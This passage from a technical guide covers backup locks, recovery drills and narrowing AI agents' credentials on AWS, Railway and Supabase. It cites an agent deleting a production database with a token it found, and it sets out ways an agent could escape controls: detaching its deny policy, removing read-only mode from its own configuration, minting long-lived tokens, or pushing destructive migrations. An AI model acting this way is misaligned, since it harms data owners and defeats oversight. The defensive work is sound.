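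The vault's lock can also stop new backups. If the lock requires copies to be kept for at least 30 days and somebody changes the backup plan to keep them for 14, new backup jobs fail and the latest backup becomes more out of date each day. GitLab's engineers learned that their nightly backups had been failing only after they had deleted data. A locked vault therefore needs an alarm for failed jobs.

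Azure's immutable vaults have three settings. "Disabled" blocks nothing. "Enabled" blocks deletions and shorter retention periods, but an administrator can switch it off. "Enabled and locked" is permanent. Microsoft notes that immutability doesn't cover operational backups of blobs, files and disks, so an auditor should check which kind of backup a company has.

| Lock | Who can lift it early |
|---|---|
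| S3 Object Lock, governance mode | Anyone with the bypass permission |
| S3 Object Lock, compliance mode | Nobody, except by closing the account |
| S3 legal hold, which has no end date | Anyone with permission to place holds |
| AWS Backup Vault Lock, governance mode | Anyone with permission to remove the lock |
| AWS Backup Vault Lock, compliance mode | Authorised users during the grace period, then nobody, except by closing the account |
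| Azure immutable vault, enabled | Anyone who can change the vault's setting |
| Azure immutable vault, enabled and locked | Nobody |

A closed AWS account can be reopened for 90 days. After that, even a compliance lock no longer protects the account's backup vaults, so the agent must not have permission to close accounts.

A lock also can't guarantee that the owner can reach the backup. AWS offers a stricter container, the logically air-gapped vault, which always uses compliance mode and keeps copies for at least seven days. AWS acknowledges that if an intruder gains root access to the backup account, the backups become inaccessible even though they are still stored safely. The owner can prepare by setting up a team of approvers who can open the vault from a separate recovery account.

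### UniSuper, May 2024

In a well-known case that involved no AI, Google Cloud deleted systems belonging to UniSuper, an Australian pension fund with more than 647,000 members. In early 2023, Google's staff used an internal tool to set up one of the fund's private clouds, a group of virtual machines reserved for a single customer, and left one parameter blank. According to Google Cloud's *Sharing details on a recent incident impacting one of our customers* (2024), the system filled in a default that the staff did not know about, which gave the private cloud a fixed term of one year with automatic deletion at the end.

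When the year ended, Google's system deleted the private cloud. UniSuper got no warning because Google sent warnings only for deletions that customers had requested. Google says its services have soft delete and advance notification "as appropriate", but doesn't explain why neither protected UniSuper.

UniSuper had a duplicate of its systems that could have kept it running after a fire or power cut, but Google's deletion removed the duplicate too. According to the joint statement UniSuper (2024) published on 8 May, the two copies were in different "geographies". Google later said that the private cloud was in one region, across two zones.

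The accounts also differ on which backups saved the data. The joint statement says that backups with another service provider "minimised data loss". The Pragmatic Engineer's *Google Cloud deletes Australian trading fund's infra* (2024) claims that without a third-party backup the fund would have lost everything it stored with Google Cloud. But Google writes that UniSuper's Cloud Storage backups in the same region survived and were instrumental in the recovery, along with third-party backup software.

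Google had an obvious interest in drawing attention to its own storage, but its version is plausible because the deletion removed one private cloud and left UniSuper's account and projects alone. If that version is correct, separate storage in the same account was enough to save at least some of the data. UniSuper could not have known that the deletion would be limited to the private cloud, so the copy at another provider was worth having.

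The recovery took days of round-the-clock work. iTnews' *UniSuper private cloud, secondary systems taken out by "rare" Google Cloud "issues"* (2024) reports that members would at first see their balances as of 29 April, and UniSuper would add later trading once its systems were back. IT Brew (2024) dates the full restoration to 15 May.

Two years later, Google Cloud suspended Railway's own account. *Incident Report* (Khanduri and De Arkland, 2026) says the account was suspended incorrectly as part of an automated action, while TechRadar's *'We are livid and still trying to get all the details'* (2026) reports that the suspension followed suspicious activity. Google restored Railway's access to the account within minutes, but the last disks took about an hour and a half to return, and the outage lasted roughly eight hours.

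Railway's dashboard and API were offline, so customers couldn't retrieve their database backups (InfoQ, 2026). A retention lock would not have helped, because nobody had deleted anything. A customer with a recent copy at another provider could have restored the database there. The copy would have to be an export in the database's standard format, since a provider's own snapshots usually work only on its own platform.

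### Recovery point and recovery time

Before choosing a backup method, a company should set targets for recovery point and recovery time, the two measures Atlassian used in 2022. AWS's *REL13-BP01 Define recovery objectives for downtime and data loss* defines the recovery point objective as the maximum acceptable time since the last recovery point, and the recovery time objective as the maximum acceptable delay between a service's interruption and its restoration.

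Suppose an online shop takes 40 orders an hour, day and night, and an agent deletes its database at 15:00. The shop makes a full backup every night at 02:00. The number of orders lost is

orders lost = orders per hour × hours since the recovery point

With only the nightly backup, that is 40 × 13 = 520 orders.

A continuous log backup can reduce this loss to almost nothing. The database writes every change to a log, and a program copies new log entries to isolated storage every few minutes. To restore the database, an engineer loads the last full backup and replays the log up to a chosen moment. If the program copies the log every five minutes, the shop loses at most the last five minutes of orders, which is three or four.

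Replaying the log takes time, though. The table assumes that the restore starts at 15:30, loading the full backup takes two hours, and replaying 13 hours of changes takes another hour.

| | Nightly backup | Nightly backup and log |
|---|---|---|
| Recovery point | 02:00 | 14:55 at worst |
| Recorded orders lost | 520 | 3 or 4 |
| Restored database ready | 17:30 | 18:30 |
| Orders that customers would normally place before then | 100 | 140 |

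If the shop's recovery point objective is one hour and its recovery time objective is four hours, the log backup meets both, but the nightly backup misses the recovery point objective. More frequent full backups would shorten recovery because less of the log would need replaying. An extra full backup at 14:00 would cut the replay to about five minutes.

A log backup has to be stored off the database's own volume. Otherwise the log disappears with the data, and the shop still loses 520 orders. The engineer also has to avoid replaying too much of the log. If the agent emptied a table with a database command, the log contains that command, and replaying the whole log empties the table again. The engineer has to find the time of the command and stop the replay just before it.

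Moving the backups can also leave a gap in coverage. AWS Backup can keep continuous backups of an RDS database in a locked vault. But when a company changes its backup rule to use another vault, the old backups keep expiring and the new job ends as "Completed with issues", according to AWS re:Post's *How do I migrate an Amazon RDS continuous backup recovery point*. After this change, the company should check that it can still restore the database to a chosen minute.

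### Restoring beside the live system

The shop doesn't have to stay closed until 18:30. It can open an empty interim database at 15:30 and take about 120 orders while the restore runs. If an engineer then copies the restored data over the interim database, those 120 orders are lost as well, much as a simple restore removed later edits in Waghmare and Sufi's tests. It is safer to restore into a separate database and merge the two:

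1. Revoke the agent's credential, so that it can't attempt any repairs during the recovery.
2. Open the interim database, and start its order numbers far above the old ones. If the last old order was number 61,240, the new ones might start at 100,001.
3. Restore the backup into a second database with no connection to the email or payment systems. Otherwise, the application may resend old confirmations or charge customers twice.
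4. Check the restored data.
5. Pause the shop for a few minutes, copy the interim orders into the restored database, and switch the shop over to it.
6. Keep the interim database until somebody has compared the result with the payment records.

Copying 120 new orders into the restored database is much quicker than copying 61,240 old ones the other way. Customers have to go first, then orders, then the items in each order, because each record refers to the one before it. For the orders, the command could be:

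`INSERT INTO restored.orders SELECT * FROM interim.orders;`

If two orders have the same number, this command fails and the engineer can investigate. Many examples online add `ON CONFLICT DO NOTHING`, which makes the database skip the second order without an error, so a merge would lose a customer's order.

The engineer has to calculate some values because neither database has the right figure. If the restored database lists 30 mugs in stock and the shop has sold 12 since the deletion, the correct stock is 18. UniSuper had the same problem on a larger scale when it had to bring its members' balances forward from 29 April. Customers who found their accounts missing may also have registered again, so the engineer should look for duplicate email addresses.

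The three or four orders from the last minutes before the deletion are in neither database. The payment processor probably has a record of them, and the shop can enter them by hand, as PocketOS's customers did for three months of bookings.

### A restore drill

The NCSC advises owners to regularly test restoring from their current backups without damaging their existing systems. The shop could run the following drill every three months, and again whenever it changes its backups or gives the agent a new credential. Someone who didn't set up the backups should run it from the written instructions.

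| Step | Pass |
|---|---|
| Use the agent's credential to delete a test backup by its version, and then to shorten its retention period | The provider rejects both requests |
| Start the restore without the production account or the company's usual sign-in | The tester reaches the backup |
| Restore to a moment chosen at random that day | The newest order is within the recovery point objective |
| Place a test order in the restored shop | It works within the recovery time objective, counted from the simulated deletion |
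| Compare row counts and sales totals with figures recorded before the drill | They match |
| Merge ten orders made after the chosen moment | All ten appear once, and no old order is missing |
| Check the live database and outgoing email | Neither has changed because of the drill |

The deletion request in the first step has to specify the version, because S3 reports success for an ordinary delete even when the locked copy survives. A locked AWS Backup vault should return the error "RecoveryPoint cannot be deleted or updated (Backup vault configured with Lock)", according to AWS re:Post. The test backup should have the shortest retention the vault allows, since nobody can delete it early.

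The second step covers cases where the backup may be intact but the customer can't reach it, because the instructions, the password manager and the sign-in system are all kept in the production account. The NCSC suggests agreeing beforehand with the backup service on another way to get access, such as a separate account or a passphrase that the customer stores on paper and gives by phone.

A drill fails if it misses any of these criteria, even if the data is restored. If a restore takes nine hours and the objective is four, the company needs either a faster method or a longer objective.

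### Cost, mistakes and the right to erasure

Storage is usually a modest expense. Suppose the shop's database is 200 GB and isolated storage costs an illustrative $0.03 per GB-month. Keeping 30 full daily copies would cost $180 a month. Locking and keeping each copy for only 14 days would reduce that to $84, and incremental backups, which store only what has changed, would cost even less. AWS charges nothing extra for the vault lock. Copies at another provider add transfer fees and staff time, which a small project might reasonably decide not to pay for.

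The more serious objection is that a lock also preserves mistakes. If somebody locks an unneeded 5 TB copy for ten years, storage will cost $18,000 at the same price, and nobody can cancel it. AWS warns that a backup with its retention set to "Always" will stay in a compliance-locked vault forever. An expert on AWS re:Post told a customer who asked about this that the only remedy was to terminate the account, which deletes all its backups.

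An agent that can create backups could make this mistake, so the vault should have a maximum retention period as well as a minimum. A company can start in governance mode, run a few drills, and switch to compliance mode once it has confirmed that the settings are right. It should also keep the locked vault in a separate account, so that production is unaffected if closing that account becomes the only way to delete the backups.

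The duty to erase personal data is harder to reconcile with a lock. If a customer makes a valid erasure request, the shop can delete their record from the live database but not from a locked backup. European regulators disagree on whether that is acceptable. *Data deletion from backups* (2025), by the Polish data protection consultancy ODO 24, reports that Poland's regulator expects companies to delete the data from backups too, if necessary by restoring each backup, removing the record and backing up again. ODO 24 considers this practically impossible, and on locked storage the old copy would remain anyway.

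Other regulators are more flexible. In the UK, the Information Commissioner's Office accepts that data may stay in a backup until the company overwrites it on an established schedule, as long as the company puts it "beyond use" and tells the person what will happen. ODO 24 reports that France's regulator takes a similar view, and that Denmark's recommends keeping a register of erasure requests when it isn't technically possible to delete the data from the backup.

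The European Data Protection Board, which brings the EU's regulators together, takes a similar view. In *Implementation of the right to erasure by controllers* (2026), it says that changing backups may not always be advisable, but that companies that leave them unchanged should keep track of erasure requests and apply them to restored systems as far as possible. Half of the authorities that responded raised concerns about how companies handle backups, and many companies had no specific procedure. The board may issue further guidance on what "without undue delay" means for backups, so the present tolerance could change.

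For the shop, a register of deleted customers solves most of the problem. Each entry needs only the customer's internal number and the date. The register has to be stored outside the database, or the agent could delete both. During a restore, the engineer deletes the listed customers again before switching the shop over, and can test this step in the drill by checking that nobody on the register has reappeared.

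A short lock reduces the remaining conflict. If backups are locked for 14 days and deleted promptly afterwards, data erased at a customer's request disappears from them within about two weeks. Monthly copies locked for a year are much harder to justify, and a company that needs them for accounting could leave out the personal data it has no duty to keep.

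## Limiting what an agent's credentials can delete

Restoring an isolated backup can take hours, so it is better if the agent's credential can't delete the original.

### How a server decides whether to allow a call

The server first identifies the holder of the token sent with a request, then checks whether that holder's permissions cover the request. If they don't, the server returns an error and changes nothing.

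A company can narrow a token's permissions in four ways:

| Limit | Example | When it would have stopped the PocketOS deletion |
|---|---|---|
| Operation | The token can change web domains but not delete volumes | Always |
| Resource | The token works only on named resources | If the production volume was not among them |
| Environment | The token works only in staging | Always, since the volume was in production |
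| Time | The token expires after an hour | If it had expired before the agent found it |

Crane and Railway disagree about which of these limits PocketOS could have used.

### Railway's four kinds of access

Crane complained that every token was "effectively root" and that nobody could limit one by operation, environment or resource. Abdelwahab replied that narrower tokens existed. The documentation from before the incident partly supports both of them.

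In January 2026, Railway's *Public API Reference* described personal, team and project tokens. Project tokens worked in only one environment. Railway added OAuth at the end of that month, according to its *Changelog #0275* (2026).

Crane was therefore wrong about environments. If PocketOS had stored only a project token for staging, Railway would presumably have rejected the request to delete the production volume.

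He was right about operations, because the documentation described no way to let any of the three token types manage domains without also letting it delete volumes. In September 2026, a customer called 0xsikipon wrote in *Project Token Can’t Rename Volumes* that project tokens could create, update and delete volumes. Crane presumably needed his token to manage production domains, and a project token for production could still have deleted the database.

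According to the same customer, project tokens can't rename a volume because the request contains only the volume's identifier, which gives Railway no environment to check. A `volumeDelete` request also contains only the identifier, so it is worth testing whether a staging token can delete a production volume.

OAuth comes closest to what Crane wanted, since its permissions have viewer, member and admin levels. A customer named brezzy1337 reported in *API token cannot perform serviceDelete mutation despite personal token with broad capability* that their token could create services but not delete them. A Railway employee replied that it must be an OAuth token, which needs admin permission for deletions, and that personal tokens "bypass that check entirely". But Railway intends OAuth for applications that act on behalf of other people, and few small companies would build such an application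 just to change some domains.

There is stronger evidence for Railway's admission that the choice of token wasn't obvious. To create the broadest token, a user selects "No workspace", which sounds like the narrowest option. In *RAILWAY_API_TOKEN not Working*, one customer, jjao, hadn't realised that workspace and account tokens were different.

Support replies have also steered customers towards broad tokens. Around June 2026, a customer named Weber ran a test query that failed because it requested the user's name and email address, which only an account token can read. Support recommended creating a token with "No workspace" selected. A different test query would have worked with the narrower token Weber already had.

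Railway now tells agents to choose the narrowest token that does the job. The current options are:

| Kind of access | What it reaches | Limit on operations | Lifetime |
|---|---|---|---|
| Account token | Everything the user can access | None documented | Until somebody deletes it |
| Workspace token | One workspace | None documented | Until somebody deletes it |
| Project token | One environment in one project | None documented | Until somebody deletes it |
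| OAuth | Workspaces or projects the user selects | Viewer, member or admin | One hour, but renewable |

Railway's *Access groups* advises customers to treat a workspace token as equivalent to administrator access. Customers who commit to a minimum spend can restrict an environment to administrators. They can also set workspace-wide rules, but the three in Railway's *Guardrails* cover public network access and deployment sources, not deletion. There is still no documented way to use the dashboard to create a token for production domains that can't delete a production volume.

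### An AWS policy that lets an agent change staging

AWS customers can limit permissions by operation in a policy attached to a user or role. The policy below is for an agent that maintains the staging environment. It assumes the company has tagged its staging servers and databases with `env` set to `staging`.

```json
{
  "Version": "2012-10-17",
  "Statement": [
    {
      "Sid": "ChangeStaging",
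      "Effect": "Allow",
      "Action": [
        "ec2:StartInstances",
        "ec2:StopInstances",
        "ec2:RebootInstances",
        "rds:RebootDBInstance",
        "rds:ModifyDBInstance"
      ],
      "Resource": "*",
      "Condition": {
        "StringEquals": { "aws:ResourceTag/env": "staging" }
      }
    },
    {
      "Sid": "NeverDeleteData",
      "Effect": "Deny",
      "Action": [
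        "rds:Delete*",
        "ec2:DeleteVolume",
        "ec2:DeleteSnapshot",
        "ec2:TerminateInstances",
        "backup:Delete*",
        "kms:ScheduleKeyDeletion"
      ],
      "Resource": "*"
    }
  ]
}
```

The first statement lets the agent restart and change staging resources but not edit tags, so the agent can't relabel a production database as staging. The agent needs a separate policy to list and inspect resources.

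The second statement denies deletion of RDS databases, their snapshots and backups, as well as disks, disk snapshots and anything in AWS Backup. It includes `ec2:TerminateInstances` because terminating a virtual server can delete its disks. A company that uses other storage services would have to add their delete operations.

AWS already refuses any request that no policy allows, which is called an implicit deny. The second statement is an explicit deny, which still applies if someone later gives the agent broader permissions. For example, if the agent gets a permission error, a hurried engineer might fix it by attaching AWS's ready-made `AdministratorAccess` policy. That policy allows every operation, including deletion, and only an explicit deny would still block deletion.

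The explicit deny wins because AWS looks for one in every applicable policy before it considers any permission to proceed, as AWS (2025) explains. If it finds one, it refuses the request. In simplified form, the rule is

allowed ⇔ ¬*D* ∧ *I* ∧ *B* ∧ *O* ∧ *S*

*D* means that a policy explicitly denies the request. Each of the other letters means that one layer allows it: *I* is the policy on the agent's own identity, *B* a boundary that caps the permissions the identity can receive, *O* the organisation's policies, and *S* a policy for the current session. If the company doesn't use *B*, *O* or *S*, that layer counts as allowing everything, but *I* has to grant the permission.

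The order of the policies therefore doesn't matter. A security team can block an operation without first finding every policy that might allow it. But no other policy can make an exception to a deny, so the deny itself has to contain any exceptions.

The simplified rule leaves out policies attached to resources such as storage buckets. Within one account, a resource's policy can grant access directly to the agent's session even if the agent's own policy, boundary and session policy don't allow it. The resource's policy can't override an explicit deny, which is another reason to write one for every deletion that matters.

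### How to stop the agent from removing the deny

An agent with administrator rights can detach the policy that restricts it. To prevent this, the company can put the deny in a service control policy (SCP) attached from its AWS organisation's management account. An SCP grants no permissions but limits every user and role in the accounts it covers, including the root user. According to AWS's *Service control policies (SCPs)*, even an administrator with full access can't perform an operation that the SCP blocks.

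If the company copied the second statement into an SCP unchanged, nobody in the account could delete a database. It can allow one exception by adding a condition:

`"Condition": {"ArnNotLike": {"aws:PrincipalArn": "arn:aws:iam::*:role/data-deletion"}}`

The deny then applies to everyone except the role `data-deletion`, which the company reserves for a person or an approval service. This is safer than denying deletion only to roles with "agent" in their names, because an agent that can create roles could create one without that word. The SCP should also stop the agent from changing who can use `data-deletion`.

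SCPs have no effect on the management account, so the agent should never hold credentials for it. They also don't restrict service-linked roles, which AWS services use to act in a customer's account. An agent that can take its account out of the organisation can also escape the SCP. AWS's *Managed policies for your organization* describes a fixed SCP that prevents accounts from leaving the organisation or being closed. AWS applies it in a new service for a limited number of customers, but other customers can write the same rule themselves.

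### Testing the policy before the agent uses it

A mistake in a service control policy (SCP) can lock people out of services they need. AWS recommends testing a policy on a separate group of accounts, moved in one at a time or in small numbers, before applying it to the whole organisation.

The tester should first confirm which credential the agent is using, since it may not be the intended one. On AWS, `aws sts get-caller-identity` shows this. For example, brezzy1337 had created a personal token but was apparently sending a different one.

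AWS's policy simulator can then evaluate the policy without sending real requests, for example with the command `aws iam simulate-custom-policy`. The result for `rds:DeleteDBInstance` should be `explicitDeny`. A result of `implicitDeny` means that the deny statement didn't match, perhaps because of a typo, and that a later policy could allow the deletion.

The `DryRun` option is enough to test disks. The remaining tests use real requests in a test account with disposable resources, such as an RDS database created for the test.

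| Request | Expected result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Restart a staging server | Allowed | The tag matches |
| Restart a production server | Refused | No policy allows it |
| Delete a staging snapshot | Refused | The agent's policy denies it |
| Delete the test database after attaching `AdministratorAccess` | Refused | The deny overrides the new permission |
| Delete it again after detaching the agent's original policy | Refused | The SCP still denies it |
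| Delete it with the `data-deletion` role | Allowed | The exception works |

The fifth row matters most, because only the SCP is left to block the deletion. The tester should remove `AdministratorAccess` afterwards.

### A separate identity that expires

An agent that uses an engineer's login has all of that engineer's permissions, as Kiro reportedly did at Amazon. An agent with its own role can have fewer permissions, and the logs record whether the agent or the engineer made each call.

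The *Top 10 for LLM Applications 2025*, from the security non-profit OWASP, gives examples of excessive permissions. One is a tool that only needs to read a database but connects with an account that can also update, insert and delete data. OWASP also recommends that the system receiving a request check whether the request is allowed, instead of leaving that decision to the language model.

A separate identity can make it harder to tell who was responsible for the agent. Railway doesn't accept project tokens on its MCP server because it wants a user's identity for billing and audit records. On AWS, a named engineer can start a temporary session under the agent's role, so a company can give the agent a separate identity and still tell who was responsible for it. The engineer can also limit the agent to one database for that task by attaching a session policy, which can remove permissions but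 not add any.

The session's credentials expire automatically. This protects against forgotten tokens like the one the PocketOS agent found, but does little against mistakes during the task, since that agent's deletion took only nine seconds.

Even short-lived credentials can't always be revoked quickly. When a user revokes an application's OAuth access on Railway, the application can't renew its token, but its existing token may work for up to an hour. Deleting an ordinary Railway API token takes effect immediately. A company should find out how quickly it can revoke an agent's access before it has to do so.

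The agent also shouldn't have permission to create tokens, or it could make one that outlasts its session. Cloudflare limits a new account token to the permissions its creator has when creating it. This stops an agent from gaining permissions, but may not stop it from keeping its existing ones after the session ends.

Tokens created before a provider tightened its rules may still be too broad. DigitalOcean (2025) planned to require every relevant scope on new tokens while letting older ones keep their existing access. Replacing old tokens is the only way to benefit from such a change.

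### Restricted MCP servers

An MCP server can have far more reach than its short list of tools suggests. Without restrictions, Supabase's server can reach every project in a customer's organisation and run commands that change databases. A customer can narrow this by adding three options to the server's address:

`?project_ref=abc123&read_only=true&features=database,docs`

One setting limits Supabase's MCP server to a single project and removes the tools for managing the whole account. Another leaves only the database and documentation tools. With `read_only` on, the server runs every query as a database user that can only read. This is more reliable than filtering queries by name because the database itself rejects changes. Supabase also disables tools for changes such as pausing a project or resetting a branch.

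But these restrictions are set in the server's URL, not in the credential. Supabase says that an OAuth application set up manually for the server currently needs write access to all available scopes. An agent that can edit its own configuration might therefore remove `read_only=true` and reconnect with full access, so the configuration should be stored where the agent can't edit it. The restrictions also wouldn't have protected the developer who lost data in July 2026, because Prisma connected directly to the database.

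Supabase advises customers not to connect the server to production, and to use read-only mode if they have to work with real data.

AWS's server has a tool that can call more than 15,000 API operations with the user's own permissions. AWS marks each request that comes through one of its managed MCP servers by setting `aws:ViaAWSMCPService` to true. A policy can then deny deletions with the condition

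`"Condition": {"Bool": {"aws:ViaAWSMCPService": "true"}}`

The engineer can still delete a database, but an agent working through the server can't. If the agent also has a command line and the engineer's credentials, it can call AWS directly. That request lacks the mark, so the deny rule doesn't apply. An agent with a command line therefore needs its own role.

AWS's sample policy for files denies `s3:DeleteObject` and `s3:DeleteBucket` when the request comes through an MCP server. It does not deny `s3:DeleteObjectVersion`, the permission to delete particular versions permanently. The sample itself allows only reading, but if a user copies the deny and has broader permissions from another policy, an agent could still permanently delete versions.

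Older restrictions may also have stopped working. Some customers had blocked AWS's server by denying operations such as `aws-mcp:InvokeMcp`, but AWS has since changed how it authorises these requests, and those deny rules no longer have any effect. The policies still look strict, so customers would discover the problem only by testing them again.

By default, Railway's server reuses the login from the user's command-line tool. The OAuth connection gives narrower access because the user selects the workspaces and projects. One of the server's predefined tools passes a plain-language request to Railway's own agent, although Abdelwahab writes that the predefined list makes it impossible for an agent to "go rogue". A version that runs on the user's computer includes `remove_volume`, which shows a preview and then requires `confirm: true`, but the agent can supply that confirmation. Railway recommends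 using the server only with non-critical environments where possible.

### Disposable database branches

A database branch is a temporary database for trying out changes. Supabase builds one from the production database's migrations, so it has the same structure. The agent can drop a table or run a faulty migration there, and the developer can reset or delete the branch afterwards.

Merging the branch is the risky step because it runs the branch's migrations on production. A migration that dropped an unused column in the branch will also drop it in production, where it may contain years of data. The server offers Supabase's `merge_branch` tool by default. It is safer to leave the branching tools out of the agent's connection and have a person read the migrations before merging.

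A branch with little or no real data also can't reveal every problem. For example, a migration that requires every customer to have a phone number will succeed on an empty table but may fail in production. Supabase still describes branching as experimental and offers it only on paid plans. A temporary database on the developer's computer gives much of the same protection, as it did in the tests by Wang and colleagues.

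### Credentials the agent can find

A narrow token offers little protection if a broader one is in a nearby file. Developers' computers often hold credentials in configuration files, environment variables, command histories and browser profiles. Railway's command-line tool also stores its login session on the computer.

Railway's MCP documentation suggests asking the agent to fetch a project's environment variables and save them in a `.env` file. Those variables often include the database password, which the agent can use to empty the database directly, regardless of the limits on its Railway token.

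A sandbox is an isolated place to run the agent, such as a container or virtual machine. It should contain the project's files but not the developer's home folder, browser profile or unrelated environment variables. It should block network connections that the task doesn't need.

For stronger protection, a small program outside the sandbox can hold the token. The agent sends its request without a credential, and the program adds the token only if the request is on an approved list. This way, the agent can't read the token or use it for anything outside its task.

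If the sandbox runs on a cloud server, the tester should also check whether the agent can get the server's own credentials. Programs running there can often request those credentials from a local network address. The company can block that address or give the server very few permissions.

A sandbox doesn't help if the agent can have another system act for it. On Railway, members who can't open a restricted production environment can still start a deployment there by pushing code, according to Railway's *Environment RBAC*. If the deployment runs database migrations, an agent could push one that drops a table, and the deployment system would run it with the production password. Someone therefore has to review the agent's code before it reaches the branch that deploys to production.

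### Data loss without permission to delete

Some operations can destroy data although their names don't include "delete":

| Permission | How it can destroy data |
|---|---|
| `rds:ModifyDBInstance` | Setting backup retention to zero removes the automated backups |
| `s3:PutObject` | A new file overwrites the old one if versioning is off |
| `s3:PutLifecycleConfiguration` | A new rule can make every file expire |
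| `backup:UpdateRecoveryPointLifecycle` | A backup can expire earlier than planned, unless a lock prevents it |
| Write access to a database | The agent can replace or empty the contents of a table |

The example policy allows `rds:ModifyDBInstance` in staging. With this permission, the agent could remove the automated backups, or change the database's main password, log in and drop the tables. This risk may be acceptable in staging but not in production, so a company that adapts the policy for production should leave out the permission and have a person change the database instance's settings.

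A complete ban on deletion also blocks some routine updates. For example, Terraform can't turn on storage encryption for an existing RDS database, so it has to replace the database. By default it deletes the old one first, so with the example policy the update fails before anything is lost. If the company has configured Terraform to create the replacement first, the company ends up with two databases and pays for both.

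It is better for the agent to stop and for a person to carry out the replacement with the `data-deletion` role, because giving the agent permission to delete would remove the protection for every other task too. That person also has to move the data across, because Terraform creates the new database empty unless its configuration names a snapshot to restore from.
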